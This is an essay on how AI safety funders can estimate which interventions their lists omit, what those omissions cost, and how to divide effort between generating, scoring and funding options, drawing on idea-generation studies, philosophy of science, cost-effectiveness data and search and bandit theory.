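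The Good–Turing estimate leads to much the same conclusion. In the first four data sets, between 85% and 90% of the ideas had no duplicate, so another student's idea would have had about that chance of being new. For classroom technologies the figure was 68%. Even after about 300 suggestions on a narrow subject, these groups still had many ideas they hadn't listed.

Both calculations estimate only what similar people would suggest. Kornish and Ulrich point out that schoolchildren, engineers and surgeons would have different ideas for surgical instruments, and you can't use one group's suggestions to estimate how many the others would add. Both also require people to answer separately. In a meeting, participants avoid repeating each other, so most suggestions occur once and the list looks less complete than it is. If people have all read the same review, they repeat its contents and the list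 looks more complete than it is.

### What counts as one idea

A small change in the definition of "the same" changes these figures considerably. Kornish and Ulrich also tried a looser rule, under which two ideas matched if half of the raters called them identical. The share of classroom ideas without a duplicate then fell from 68% to 25%. They also sorted the ideas into groups that met a shared need, and into broader categories. A travel case for jewellery and a compact traveller's kit meet the same need, while an idea for packing suitcases belongs with them only in the wider category of travel. They estimated the total at each level, allowing for some ideas being more popular than others:

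| What counts as one item | Ventures found | Ventures, estimated total | Classroom technologies found | Classroom technologies, estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate idea | 220 | 2,268 | 271 | 1,192 |
| A shared need | 110 | 158 | 99 | 116 |
| A broad category | 69 | 82 | 62 | 69 |

The students had therefore found about 10% of the possible ventures but 84% of the categories of venture. Similarly, a list of AI safety work could include nearly every broad field, such as interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and law, and still omit 90% of the projects within them.

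A funder should count what her list leaves out at the level at which she makes decisions. Missing 2,000 projects matters little if she divides a budget between whole fields, but it matters a lot if she funds single projects, even if her list includes every field. To compare two lists, she also has to break both into equally specific items. Otherwise "testing models for dangerous abilities" on one list could match six items on the other, or none.

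### Testing old lists against later priorities

A more direct check is to look in an old list for things that experts later considered important. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) scores 12 problems from one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Its "Directions" passages propose specific research on each problem. These make a fair comparison possible, because a problem's name alone can be too vague to match with anything.

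Two later sets of priorities can serve as the standard. One is the 15 leading areas in the 2025 survey, and the other comes from Bengio and colleagues, who in 2026 called three priorities critical: preventing and withstanding misuse, making models safe when anyone can download them, and testing and controlling AI that resists oversight. They also added societal resilience, society's ability to cope when prevention fails, as a main part of their agenda.

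The matching rule gives each later priority one of three grades. A priority is *named* if the 2021 Directions propose substantially the same work, *general only* if they propose just a broader kind of work that would include it, and *absent* if they propose neither.

| Grade | Leading areas in 2025 | Priorities in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named | Forecasting new abilities; testing for deception; monitoring AI agents; finding hidden abilities; managing conflicts between values | Misuse |
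| General only | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; tests of hacking ability; measuring cyber threats; understanding how models reason; validating interpretability methods; evaluation methods; controlling untrusted models | AI that resists oversight; societal resilience |
| Absent | Measuring how groups of AI agents behave; security among agents; unexpected behaviour when agents interact | Downloadable models |

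The list left out three of the 15 areas from 2025 and one of the four priorities from 2026 if general mentions count as coverage, and ten of the 15 and three of the four if they don't. Tests for whether a model can help with weapons show why the result depends so much on this rule. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a constantly growing set of tests for hazardous abilities, such as running malicious code, producing illegal content and writing convincing falsehoods. Someone could fairly say that this includes tests for help with weapons, or that a funder reading it in 2021 would not have thought of paying for them.

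The old table also divided the subject very differently. Five of the 15 areas from 2025 correspond to one part of a single row in that table, "hidden model functionality", which also covered secret triggers that an attacker plants in a model.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an earlier agenda by Amodei, Olah and others, leaves out much more. It lists five problems: harmful side effects, systems that exploit flaws in their reward, supervision when human feedback is expensive, safe exploration, and conditions that differ from those in training. Judged by these headings alone, which is a harsher test, it omits 14 of the 15 areas from 2025 and three of the four priorities from 2026. The remaining area from 2025, monitoring AI agents, broadly matches the problem of supervision.

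Some of these omissions were hardly mistakes. In 2016 no language model could have helped anyone build a weapon, so it would have been odd to recommend testing for that. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that they had five years of hindsight, and that some of the problems they listed came from recent progress in machine learning. The comparison therefore mixes interventions that people overlooked with ones that only became relevant later. A funder can add newly relevant interventions by updating her list regularly, but she needs a better search to find the overlooked ones.

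The 2021 table had no scores for some other ideas that were already known. The 2021 paper mentioned that using machine learning to help people cooperate might become a research area, and it had one sentence on power-seeking. A year later, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) included a revised table of 12 problems, which gave each of these a row and top marks for importance and neglectedness. The revised table also added a row for transparency, meaning research that helps people understand the inner workings of models.

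A later list may be wrong about what matters, so an intervention it adds isn't necessarily an important omission from the older list. Hendrycks contributed to both the older list and the Singapore Consensus, which may have made them more alike. The test also misses any intervention that the later lists leave out too, so it can't give an upper limit on the omissions.

The estimate also depends on what the list is compared with. When the leaders polled in 2026 chose which kinds of work most needed more resources, the top four were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth of 14. None of the top four has a row in the 2021 table, because Hendrycks and colleagues covered only technical work, though they said policy would be essential. This gap matters if a funder uses the table to divide a whole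 budget, but not if they use it only to choose research projects.

### The argument from history

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about how much scientists fail to think of. In 1989 Bas van Fraassen pointed out that scientists who choose the best available explanation may be choosing the best of a "bad lot", because they may not have considered the true one. He took it as evident that many theories nobody has formulated explain the evidence at least as well as the best current ones.

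Scientists often list the possible theories, reject all but one and accept the survivor. This works only if the list includes every serious possibility, and Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) uses historical cases to argue that it often doesn't. Darwin, for example, thought that parents' features directly caused the same features in their offspring, and failed to consider that both might have a common cause in genetic material. Francis Galton and August Weismann also missed possibilities that biologists later accepted. Stanford inferred that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too, and called this *the problem of unconceived alternatives*. The same procedure would work for interventions: researchers would find out how often past experts overlooked good ones, and assume that present experts are no better.

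Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith replied that Stanford had mostly shown the failures of three individuals over 25 years. They argued that other scientists soon filled the gaps, and that science now has far more people to look for them. This defends science well, but it is a weaker defence of a funder's list, which a handful of people may have written in a few weeks. Filling a gap can also take decades. Darwin published his theory of heredity in 1868, and biologists took up Gregor Mendel's work on inherited factors only in 1900, although it had been in print since 1866. In the terms used for interventions, Mendel's theory was arguably unlisted for most of that time rather than unconceived.

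Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, accepts that individual scientists are bad at noticing alternatives, but denies that there must always be more to notice. People can often fail to spot tigers without a tiger always being nearby. There may be only a few serious alternatives in each area, in which case every discovery leaves fewer to find. He also considers Stanford's sample biased because it consists of successive theories about the same thing, and at most one of these can be right. He concludes that Stanford hasn't shown that current theories have serious unconceived rivals, and that defenders of those theories haven't shown that they don't.

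His objection also applies to the test of old lists. People can see an omission only once somebody has identified the missing intervention, so a complete list looks the same as one with undiscovered gaps. Finding ten omissions in an old list shows that it was incomplete, but not that the current list is missing ten more.

Rival theories exclude each other, so if an unconceived theory is true, the accepted one is false. But several interventions can work at once, and if outside testing of models reduces risk, it will still do so after someone thinks of a better idea. A funder can therefore choose the best item on her list without believing that it's the best one possible, and van Fraassen's objection doesn't make her choice irrational.

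On the other hand, interventions are less constrained than scientific theories. Muntean (2025) argues that theories about neighbouring subjects have to be consistent with each other, which leaves fewer serious unconceived alternatives. A fellowship programme and a treaty don't have to be consistent in this way. They do have to be legal, affordable and acceptable to the people involved, but those limits change. The facts of heredity are the same now as in 1868, whereas every new kind of AI system makes possible or worthwhile some interventions that weren't before. New interventions are therefore unlikely to run out while the technology is still changing quickly. History gives a funder good reason to expect that a list omits some interventions, but no way to estimate how many.

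### Why a count is not a value

Capture-recapture estimates how many interventions are missing from the two lists, but even a perfect count would not show how good they are, which is what the funder most wants to know. The 42 missing interventions could all be worse than anything already on the lists, or one could be as good as the near-miss scheme that scored 28.

Kornish and Ulrich tested whether unusual ideas were better on average by checking whether an idea's rating depended on how many similar ideas the pool contained. Between 10 and 20 classmates had rated each idea from 1 to 10. The researchers ran two tests on each of five data sets. Ideas with more similar ideas in the pool scored higher in five of the ten tests, and more unusual ideas did not score significantly higher in any. The effect was small. In the data set where it was largest, having four more similar ideas in the pool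 was associated with a rating about a quarter of a point higher.

This is a useful warning against funding an idea because it's strange. If several people independently suggest the same product, many customers may want it. However, the raters came from the classes that produced the ideas, so a theme that interested a class could have attracted both more ideas and higher ratings. AI safety interventions also don't need to appeal to customers, and one that many people propose may be less neglected. Finally, the finding concerns typical ideas, while a funder looking for omissions mainly cares about the rare excellent one.

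## Calculating what the missing options cost

A list can omit hundreds of interventions at no cost, so long as the best one is on it. What a funder loses by choosing from a fixed list is the gap between the best option she could have found and the best one she has:

cost of the omissions = expected value of the best attainable option − expected value of the best listed option

In the example with the near-miss scheme, one extra person would cut extinction risk by 0.001% by working on the scheme, but by only about 0.000003% by working on outside testing, the best listed candidate. Because the list omits the scheme, the funder misses nearly all the risk reduction she could have achieved.

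An option is attainable only if a search could find it in time and the funder could still pay for it. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* gives the example of vaccinating children, which was one of the most cost-effective interventions in global health data. The Gates Foundation and international aid agencies have since taken up almost all of those opportunities, so a small charity would lose little today by leaving vaccination off its list. The formula also leaves out the cost of the search.

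### The chance that the best option is missing

O'Brien and colleagues asked experts to score 105 research areas, and the experts suggested 16 more that nobody scored. Suppose those 16 are no different in kind from the 105, so that knowing which group an area came from would tell you nothing about its value. Each of the 121 areas is then equally likely to be the best, and the chance that the best one is among the 16 is

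16 ÷ 121 ≈ 13%

This depends only on how the areas rank, so it holds whether the best area is 1% or a thousand times better than the runner-up.

The published ranking leaves out 29 of the 105 areas because they had too few ratings. A funder who works from it sees 76 of 121 areas, so the chance that the best one is missing rises to 45 ÷ 121, or 37%. The same calculation works when the total is an estimate. In the earlier example of two people's lists, about 42 of 100 interventions were on neither list, so the chance would be 42%.

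### How the loss depends on the spread

To turn a chance of missing the best option into a loss, the funder needs to know how unequal the options are. In a Pareto distribution, the share of interventions worth more than x times the least valuable one is x^(−α). With α = 1.5, about one intervention in 32 is worth at least ten times the minimum, and with α = 3, only one in a thousand is. (If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite and the calculation breaks down.)

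A list of n interventions should contain about n × x^(−α) that exceed x. The best one usually lies near the point where this number falls to one:

n × x^(−α) = 1, so x = n^(1/α)

The exact expected value of the best option is larger by a factor that hardly depends on n, so the factor cancels when you compare two lists. Doubling the length of the list multiplies the expected value of the best option by 2^(1/α), which is an increase of 59% if α is 1.5 and 26% if α is 3.

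Very high values are much rarer in an exponential distribution. The share of interventions worth more than x times the average is e^(−x), so only about one in 22,000 is worth more than ten times the average. By the same reasoning, the expected value of the best of n interventions grows with the logarithm of n. Doubling the list therefore raises that expected value by about 0.69 times the average, however long the list already is.

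The table applies this to the step from 105 areas to 121, counting an average intervention as 1:

| Spread of values | Expected best of 105 | Expected best of 121 | Difference | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 19.9 | 21.9 | 2.0 | 9.9% |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 4.8% |
| Exponential | 5.2 | 5.4 | 0.14 | 2.7% |

These are averages over many possible lists. In 87% of cases, the best area is already among the 105 and the funder loses nothing. In the other 13%, she loses the value of about 15 average interventions if α is 1.5, but only about one if the spread is exponential. Extending the list therefore usually gains her nothing, and the size of the gain in the remaining cases depends on the spread.

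The gap is wider for someone who sees only the 76 ranked areas. Adding the other 45 would raise the expected value of her best option by 36% with α = 1.5 and by 9% with an exponential distribution.

### How unequal interventions are

The best evidence on how widely interventions vary in cost-effectiveness comes from global health, where researchers can compare very different interventions on one scale. They usually use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which counts years lost to early death plus years lived with an illness, weighted by its severity. *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord, 2013) examines estimates for 108 interventions in poor countries. They ranged from 0.02 to 300 DALYs prevented per $1,000, with a median of 5, so the best intervention was about 60 times as cost-effective as the median. If a donor funded all 108 equally, the top fifth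 would produce 80% of the benefit. Smallpox eradication, which wasn't on the list, cost less than $15 per life saved and was more cost-effective than any of the 108.

80,000 Hours looked for the same pattern in other data, including estimates for education, climate policy and American social programmes. In the larger datasets, the top 2.5% of interventions were roughly 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the average. In a Pareto distribution, the top 2.5% average 40^(1/α) times the mean, so these ratios correspond to a very heavy tail, with α between about 1.8 and 1.2.

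The true spread is probably smaller, because some interventions rank at the top of a table partly due to scoring noise. Ord's source listed insecticide-treated bednets as preventing 90 DALYs per $1,000. By 2022 the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate was equivalent to about 6, although GiveWell still considered bednets one of the best things to fund. 80,000 Hours attributes most of this fifteenfold drop to better estimates and some of it to donors having used up the best opportunities.

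Measuring results afterwards also exaggerates the differences a funder could have acted on. If a thousand people buy lottery tickets and one wins, the payoffs are extremely unequal, but every ticket was worth the same beforehand. Ord's figure for smallpox has this problem, because eradication might have failed.

After allowing for such errors, 80,000 Hours guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable interventions are 3 to 10 times as good as the average. That corresponds to an α between about 3.4 and 1.6, so adding 16 areas to 105 would raise the expected best by 4% to 9%. This conversion is rough because the data look closer to a lognormal distribution than a power law. A lognormal also has a heavy tail, but its expected best grows more slowly once a list is very long. With a hundred or so interventions, the two distributions are hard to tell apart.

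It is even less clear which figure suits AI safety. Narrow sets of interventions tend to differ less. In the database of American social programmes, the top 2.5% were 16 times as good as the average, but among school programmes alone, the top 2.5% were only 6 times as good. A list restricted to technical research is narrow too. But nearly all of these datasets leave out advocacy and basic research because trials can't measure them, and AI safety consists largely of both. 80,000 Hours thinks that including such work might widen the spread by another factor of 2 to 10, but this is an impression, since there are no data on it.

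No comparable dataset for AI safety seems to exist. In the forum discussion *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a member of the funding platform Manifund wrote in April 2026 that Manifund had published one cost-effectiveness analysis, of AI safety YouTubers, and had no others on the way. Another participant pointed out that AI changes faster than global health, so estimates stay useful for less time.

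The forecasting company FutureSearch produced forecasts for many individual AI safety grants in mid-2026, but it judged each grant by a different outcome. One grant counts as a success if two official documents cite the organisation's new research as a basis for action, and another if the organisation gets signatures from 250 lawmakers. These forecasts may help a donor decide how much to give to each organisation, but they can't show how many times better one grant is than another, because nobody knows how the value of a citation compares with that of a signature.

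The scores that O'Brien and colleagues published also can't show whether the value of different areas has a heavy tail, because they are capped at 25. The leading area scored 21.25, so an unlisted area could have outscored it by at most 18%, even if it were worth a thousand times as much. The cap hides large differences among the best areas, where a heavy tail would appear.

Gekker and colleagues' workshop had the opposite problem. Its results were spread widely partly because the researchers chose a very wide scale.

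### Are the missing ideas as good as the listed ones?

The 13% figure assumes that each of the 16 late suggestions is as likely to be the best as each of the 105 already listed. That may overstate their chances, because people tend to write down the obvious good ideas first, and 80,000 Hours notes that researchers test interventions because they already look promising. If each of the 16 were half as likely to be the best as each of the 105, the chance of missing the best would fall from 13% to 7%. Some of the 16 may also be variations on areas already listed. A close variation is usually worth about as much as the original, so it offers little chance of a large gain.

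But later ideas can draw on newer knowledge. For example, reasoning models spread after the team had drawn up its list, and they made new kinds of research worthwhile. If each late suggestion were twice as likely to be the best as each listed area, the chance would rise to 23%. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave top marks to two late additions in 2022, but this is only weak evidence that late suggestions are more likely to be the best, because they scored additions they had chosen themselves.

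Kornish and Ulrich found that unusual ideas were no better than common ones, which is weak evidence on the other side, but nobody has measured anything similar for AI safety. A range of 7% to 23% is probably a fairer summary than 13%, and even that range depends on guesses about how the two groups differ.

The calculation also assumes that the funder picks only one option, which real funders rarely do. By mid-2026, for example, Manifund had made 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million in total. But a funder who backs many options can still miss some of the best ones. Suppose she divides her money equally among the 20 best areas she can see. If the 16 late suggestions are typical, on average two or three of them will belong in the true top 20, and there is a 96% chance that at least one will.

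Her proportional loss is no smaller than before. In a Pareto distribution, lengthening the list raises the expected value of every rank by about the same percentage, so the top 20 together improve by about 10% if α is 1.5, just as the single best does. In an exponential distribution, they improve by about 5%, twice as much as the single best. Spreading the money replaces a small chance of a large loss with a moderate loss that is almost certain.

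Having several funders helps more. At Manifund, 22 people each choose their own grants, and one may favour an idea that another has never heard of. The field loses only the interventions that every funder overlooks or rejects, so a funder loses very little by omitting one that others would fully fund anyway.

All of these figures are also somewhat too high, because they don't account for scoring noise, which will sometimes keep the funder from recognising the best option even when it is on her list.

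### When even the listed options can't be compared

The definition of the cost assumes that a funder can compare the expected values of two options. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that people who give weight to all the consequences of their actions, however distant, cannot do this. *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) concerns unforeseen consequences, not missing interventions. To say that outside testing does more good than fellowships, a funder has to weigh everything each might lead to, including futures she has never imagined and others she can picture only vaguely.

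Suppose an intervention shifts 10 percentage points of probability from a future run by uncontrolled AI to a good future and, as a side effect, one point from the uncontrolled future to one under malevolent control. The intervention does good overall unless the drop in value from the uncontrolled future to the malevolent one is more than ten times the rise to the good one. Someone with only a vague idea of these futures might find ratios of two and fifty equally reasonable, so she can't say whether the intervention helps or harms, even though it is ten times as likely to do what she intended as to backfire.

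DiGiovanni argues that the funder can't assume the unforeseen effects cancel out, because each newly discovered effect also changes what the funder should expect of those still undiscovered, and the funder has no reason to think that these changes balance exactly. The options are therefore not tied. If they were, a small extra benefit to one would make it better, but in DiGiovanni's view it wouldn't here, because the funder's uncertainty is far larger than any small benefit.

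If this is right, the loss from the omissions has no definite size, and it isn't clear that adding a better-looking option would be an improvement. A 122nd research area would be one more that the funder couldn't rank. But she also has no impartial reason to choose the top item on the fixed list, so this doesn't support keeping to the list. Paying for more research wouldn't solve this problem, because that also has unforeseen consequences. It might, for example, draw money away from something that would have turned out well. The one discovery that would clearly help is an intervention that does good in almost any future, and DiGiovanni knows of no convincing example.

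Tremlett and Aldred's *Announcing* (2026) invited critical essays on the argument, with $7,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 more for an exceptional essay. EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) collected a selection of the entries that August.

Some critics think a rational person can't leave her probabilities vague. Suppose she is offered two bets on tomorrow's weather. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Together they guarantee a profit of $5. If she will say only that the chance of rain is between 10% and 90%, she might decline both, since each looks bad at one end of her range. These critics conclude that the funder should act on her best single estimate, which makes the loss from a missing option well defined again. DiGiovanni objects that any precision beyond what the evidence supports is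 arbitrary. The bets don't fully answer this objection, because someone with vague probabilities can still see that the pair is a sure gain and accept both.

Another critic argues that the standard is too strict, since we also can't rule out some unimagined mechanism that would stop the sun from rising tomorrow. We still expect the sun to rise because the prediction rests on a known mechanism and nobody has found a specific reason to doubt it. Judgements about reducing extinction risk could have the same structure. The argument is weaker for the total welfare of all beings in the far future, because nobody has ever checked a prediction about it, whereas people have predicted sunrises successfully many times. DiGiovanni considers claims about that total extraordinary and thinks they need correspondingly strong support.

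A third proposal is for the funder to set aside the effects she can't assess and base her decision on those she can. DiGiovanni has some sympathy for this, but points out that effects can be divided in many ways, and different divisions favour different choices.

For many funders, the most useful reply is that the argument has limited scope. DiGiovanni grants that it doesn't apply to people who care specifically about the near term. Over the next 20 years, a funder can try to prevent the kind of disaster that the 2025 survey asked about without taking a view on the distant future. She can then compare the options on her list, though with difficulty, and use the formula to calculate what she loses if one is missing. Someone who funds AI safety mainly to benefit the very distant future can't use this reply and needs one of the others to succeed.

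## Dividing effort between generating, scoring and doing

Finding a missing option takes time that the funder could spend scoring the options she has or doing the work she has already chosen. How much time each activity deserves depends mainly on how widely the options differ in value, how accurately she can score them and how long it takes to find another.

### One formula for more candidates and better scores

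Suppose the true values of the candidates follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The funder scores n of them and picks the one with the highest score. Her expected gain over an average candidate is

gain = σ × ρ × m(n)

Here ρ is the correlation between scores and true values, which is 0 if the scores are pure noise and 1 if they are perfect. The last term, m(n), is the expected value of the largest of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

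*Sampling with Costs* (Skufca and ben-Avraham, 2015) derives this for a committee deciding how many people to interview for a job. If the scoring error has standard deviation b, the scores have standard deviation √(σ² + b²), so the top score should beat the average by √(σ² + b²) × m(n). On average, only a fraction σ² ÷ (σ² + b²) of that lead is real, and the rest is scoring error. Multiplying the lead by this fraction gives σ × m(n) × σ ÷ √(σ² + b²), where σ ÷ √(σ² + b²) is ρ.

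Going from 10 candidates to 20 raises the gain by 21%, while raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.7 raises it by 40%. That looks like a clear win for scoring, but the two improvements don't cost the same. The usual way to raise ρ is to average several independent assessments, and if one assessment has a ρ of 0.5, it takes about three to reach 0.7. With 30 assessments to use, the funder could do any of the following:

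| Plan | ρ | m(n) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 10 candidates three times each | 0.71 | 1.54 | 1.09σ |
| Score 15 candidates twice each | 0.63 | 1.74 | 1.10σ |
| Score 30 candidates once each | 0.50 | 2.04 | 1.02σ |

The plans are within 8% of each other, even before counting the time needed to think of the extra candidates. So if values are normally distributed and the funder already has ten decent candidates, she has little reason to look for more.

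However, the calculation overstates the benefit of repeated scoring, because assessors tend to make the same mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) deals with this problem in AI systems that generate several answers and check them. Repeated checks of one answer aren't independent, and checking again can hurt as well as help. Suppose half of the variance in the funder's scoring error is common to all her assessors, perhaps because they have read the same papers. Three assessments then give a ρ of only 0.58, and no number of assessments can raise it above 0.63.

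The two factors multiply, so the better choice also depends on where the funder starts. If her scores already have a correlation of 0.9 with true value, making them perfect adds only 11%, and doubling a list of ten helps more. If her scores barely correlate with true value, a longer list adds little because she can't tell which of the new candidates are good.

Skufca and ben-Avraham add that people under pressure to keep the process short should try at least three candidates or none. Because m(3) is exactly one and a half times m(2), whenever scoring two candidates is worth the cost, scoring three is worth 50% more. They also calculate that if the cost per interview falls by 90%, a committee that would have interviewed 10 people should interview 70, but its expected gain rises by only about 55%.

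Plant breeders have long used a similar formula. According to the 2026 review *Statistics and data science unlock the predictive power of quantitative genetics*, their expected improvement depends on how strictly they select, how accurately they measure, how much the plants vary genetically and how long each round of breeding takes. Breeders must also choose between growing more varieties and repeating the trials of the ones they have. Lorenz (2013), in *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection*, notes that selecting by genetic markers shifts the balance towards more varieties, because the same gene appears in many plants and a trial of one therefore provides information about others. Interventions can share parts as well. If ten proposals all rely on company staff reporting hazards, a careful study of one should make the scores of the other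 nine more accurate, so the funder can score each of them less thoroughly.

### What heavy tails change

A normal distribution contains hardly any exceptional candidates, which is why m(n) grows so slowly. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the values are normal, which gives it a heavy tail. Scoring errors may also work in multiples, so that an assessor overrates one candidate threefold and underrates another by half. With ρ measured on the logarithmic scale, the expected gain over an average candidate rises as follows:

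| Spread of true values | From 10 to 20 candidates | From ρ = 0.5 to ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +21% | +40% |
| Lognormal, top 2.5% worth 10 times the average | +38% | +54% |
| Lognormal, top 2.5% worth 25 times the average | +53% | +54% |

The second row is at the top of 80,000 Hours' range for measurable interventions. The third is plausible if unmeasurable work varies even more. Heavy tails make both improvements more valuable, especially the longer list, and in the third row the two are about equally valuable. Since better scoring takes roughly three assessments per candidate instead of one, the longer list may well achieve the same result with less work.

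If errors do not grow with value, heavy tails favour the longer list even more strongly. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) studies how a company should divide its users among experiments on new product features. With thin tails, the company should run a few large experiments, because a small one is unlikely to change anyone's mind. It should run many small ones if the tails are very heavy, because most of the value then comes from a few huge successes that even a crude test detects. The dividing line is whether the distribution's third moment (the average cube of the values) is finite. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) points out that the thin-tailed result holds only if the company has few enough users to test on.

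Azevedo and co-authors looked at about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The distribution of the experiments' effects had such heavy tails that its variance appeared to be infinite. The researchers concluded that Bing's experiments, which averaged about 20 million users, were larger than they needed to be. Bing could run 20% more experiments if it stopped filtering out ideas beforehand.

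For a Pareto distribution, the third moment is infinite if α is 3 or less. Most of the 1.6 to 3.4 range that matches 80,000 Hours' guess is below 3, which would seem to favour many rough assessments over a few thorough ones if errors were normally distributed, as the result assumes. That assumption is reasonable for an average over 20 million people, but much less so for an expert's opinion of a treaty, which might be wrong by a factor of a hundred. When errors are that large, a wildly overrated bad idea looks the same as a breakthrough, and the funder needs a second opinion to tell them apart. Bing could also adopt every idea that passed, whereas a funder with one grant has to choose between them.

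### Weitzman's rule for searching

The formula suits someone who fixes the number of candidates in advance. A funder who looks at candidates one by one can decide after each whether to continue. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves this problem for a searcher opening closed boxes. Each box holds an unknown reward and costs something to open, and when the searcher stops, she keeps the best reward she has found.

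Every box has a *reservation price*, z, the reward in hand at which she would be indifferent between stopping and opening that box. If there is no delay before she learns what is inside, z solves

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

where c is the cost of opening the box and X is the reward in it. The right-hand side is the average amount by which the new reward improves on z, counting it as zero when it is worse. She should always open the box with the highest z next, and stop once her best reward exceeds the z of every box still closed.

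If all the boxes are alike, she opens them until she finds a reward greater than z. With c = 0.1 and rewards from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the equation becomes 0.1 = e^(−z), so z is 2.3. One box in ten beats that, so on average she opens ten boxes and spends 1 on searching. With rewards from a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and exponent 2, the equation becomes 0.1 = 1 ÷ z, so z is 10. Only one box in a hundred beats that, so on average she opens a hundred boxes, spends 10 on searching, and gets a reward of 20.

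The average Pareto reward is only twice the average exponential one, but it justifies ten times as much searching. If the funder mistakes Pareto rewards for exponential ones, she will stop when she finds a reward of at least 2.3 and lose most of what she could have gained. If she mistakes exponential rewards for Pareto ones, she will spend years waiting for a reward of at least 10, which comes up about once in 22,000 tries.

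The rule also affects which candidates to examine first. In one of Weitzman's examples, a company needs a cheaper way to make a product and can research two technologies. The first costs 15 to develop and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. The second costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. On its own, the first is worth 55.5 and the second only 19.7, yet the company should start with the second because its reservation price is about 58, against 56 for the first. If the second technology succeeds, the company need not pay to develop the first, and if it fails, the company can still develop the first.

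A reservation price therefore doesn't depend on how bad the bad outcomes are, as long as the searcher can reject them. Weitzman concludes that long shots with high payoffs should be "prime candidates for early investigation". This supports examining a strange proposal before a solid one, but not funding it. The argument also assumes that investigating an option reveals its true value, which research on a policy to prevent an AI catastrophe cannot do.

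Weitzman acknowledged that his model omits deadlines and new opportunities that turn up during the search, among other things. The searcher chooses from a fixed list of boxes. Pavan and Fershtman (2020), in *Sequential Learning with Endogenous Consideration Sets*, remove that restriction by letting the searcher either examine an option she knows about or look for new ones. Looking for new ones has its own reservation price, and at each step she takes the action with the highest reservation price.

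In their model, a searcher who sets aside her old options to look for new ones returns to them only if new ones become harder to find. She began searching because it was better than using any of the old options, and that stays true as long as searching works as well as before. It is therefore hard for a funder to justify searching only once, when she draws up her list, unless she expects later searches to yield less. That may be a fair expectation after 200 suggestions on a narrow subject, but it is less so in a field where new kinds of AI system keep making new interventions worthwhile.

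### How many options to try

Weitzman's searcher learns the value of a box by opening it once. When each look gives only a noisy result, she must also decide how often to look again. Mathematicians call this a *bandit problem*, after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with a limited number of plays must choose which machine to play next without knowing the machines' average payouts.

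When there are too many machines for the number of plays, trying each one even once wastes plays. Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, show that with T plays the gambler should pick about √T machines at random and ignore the rest. That means about 10 machines for 100 plays and 100 for 10,000. In their simulations, trying each of these machines once and then always playing the one with the best average so far did very well. This approach can go badly wrong when there are few machines, because one unlucky start can make the gambler abandon the best one permanently. With many machines, there is usually another that is nearly as good.

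The gambler in that result wants the highest total winnings, so every play on a poor machine lowers the total. A funder who commissions research before making one large grant cares only about the final choice. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2015) shows that she should try more options, because poor options tried during the research don't count against her. The right number of options depends on how rare the good ones are. If the share of options within a distance ε of the best is proportional to ε, about √T is still right. If it is proportional to ε² or a higher power, near-best options are much rarer. The number then grows almost as fast as T, and she can examine most of them only once or twice.

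These results assume that values have an upper limit and that plenty of options come close to it. The theorems don't cover cases where one option is a thousand times better than the typical one, because almost no others come close to it. However, the way the results change as near-best options become rarer suggests trying more options in such cases. The theorems also give the number of options to try only up to a constant factor, which depends on details a funder won't know, so "about ten" for 100 assessments could easily be five or thirty.

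Funders can also score in two stages, with a quick look at everything and a thorough check of whatever seems promising. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out the best policy for AI systems that produce many answers to a problem, score them cheaply and send some to an expensive checker. The system should check an answer only if its chance of passing is above a threshold τ, which solves an equation of the same form as Weitzman's:

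(cost of a check) × E[max(h − τ, 0)] = τ × (cost of one more answer)

where h is the chance that a newly generated answer would pass, judging by its cheap score. As an illustration, say that thinking of an idea and scoring it roughly takes a week, and that a thorough check takes four. A tenth of ideas turn out to have a 30% chance of passing and the rest have a 2% chance. The threshold is then about 9%. By checking only the promising tenth, the funder needs about 47 weeks on average to find an idea that passes, compared with 104 if she checks everything.

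Dughmi and colleagues found that the best balance between generating and checking answers depended on the problem. Easy problems needed a few answers and one check, while hard ones needed orders of magnitude more answers and several checks. They therefore designed a method that starts with few answers and checks, then adds more of both until an answer passes. It used 2.9 times fewer resources than the best fixed policy on maths problems and 5.5 times fewer on programming problems, at the same success rate. A funder could copy this by generating five ideas and checking the best one, then generating ten more if it fails.

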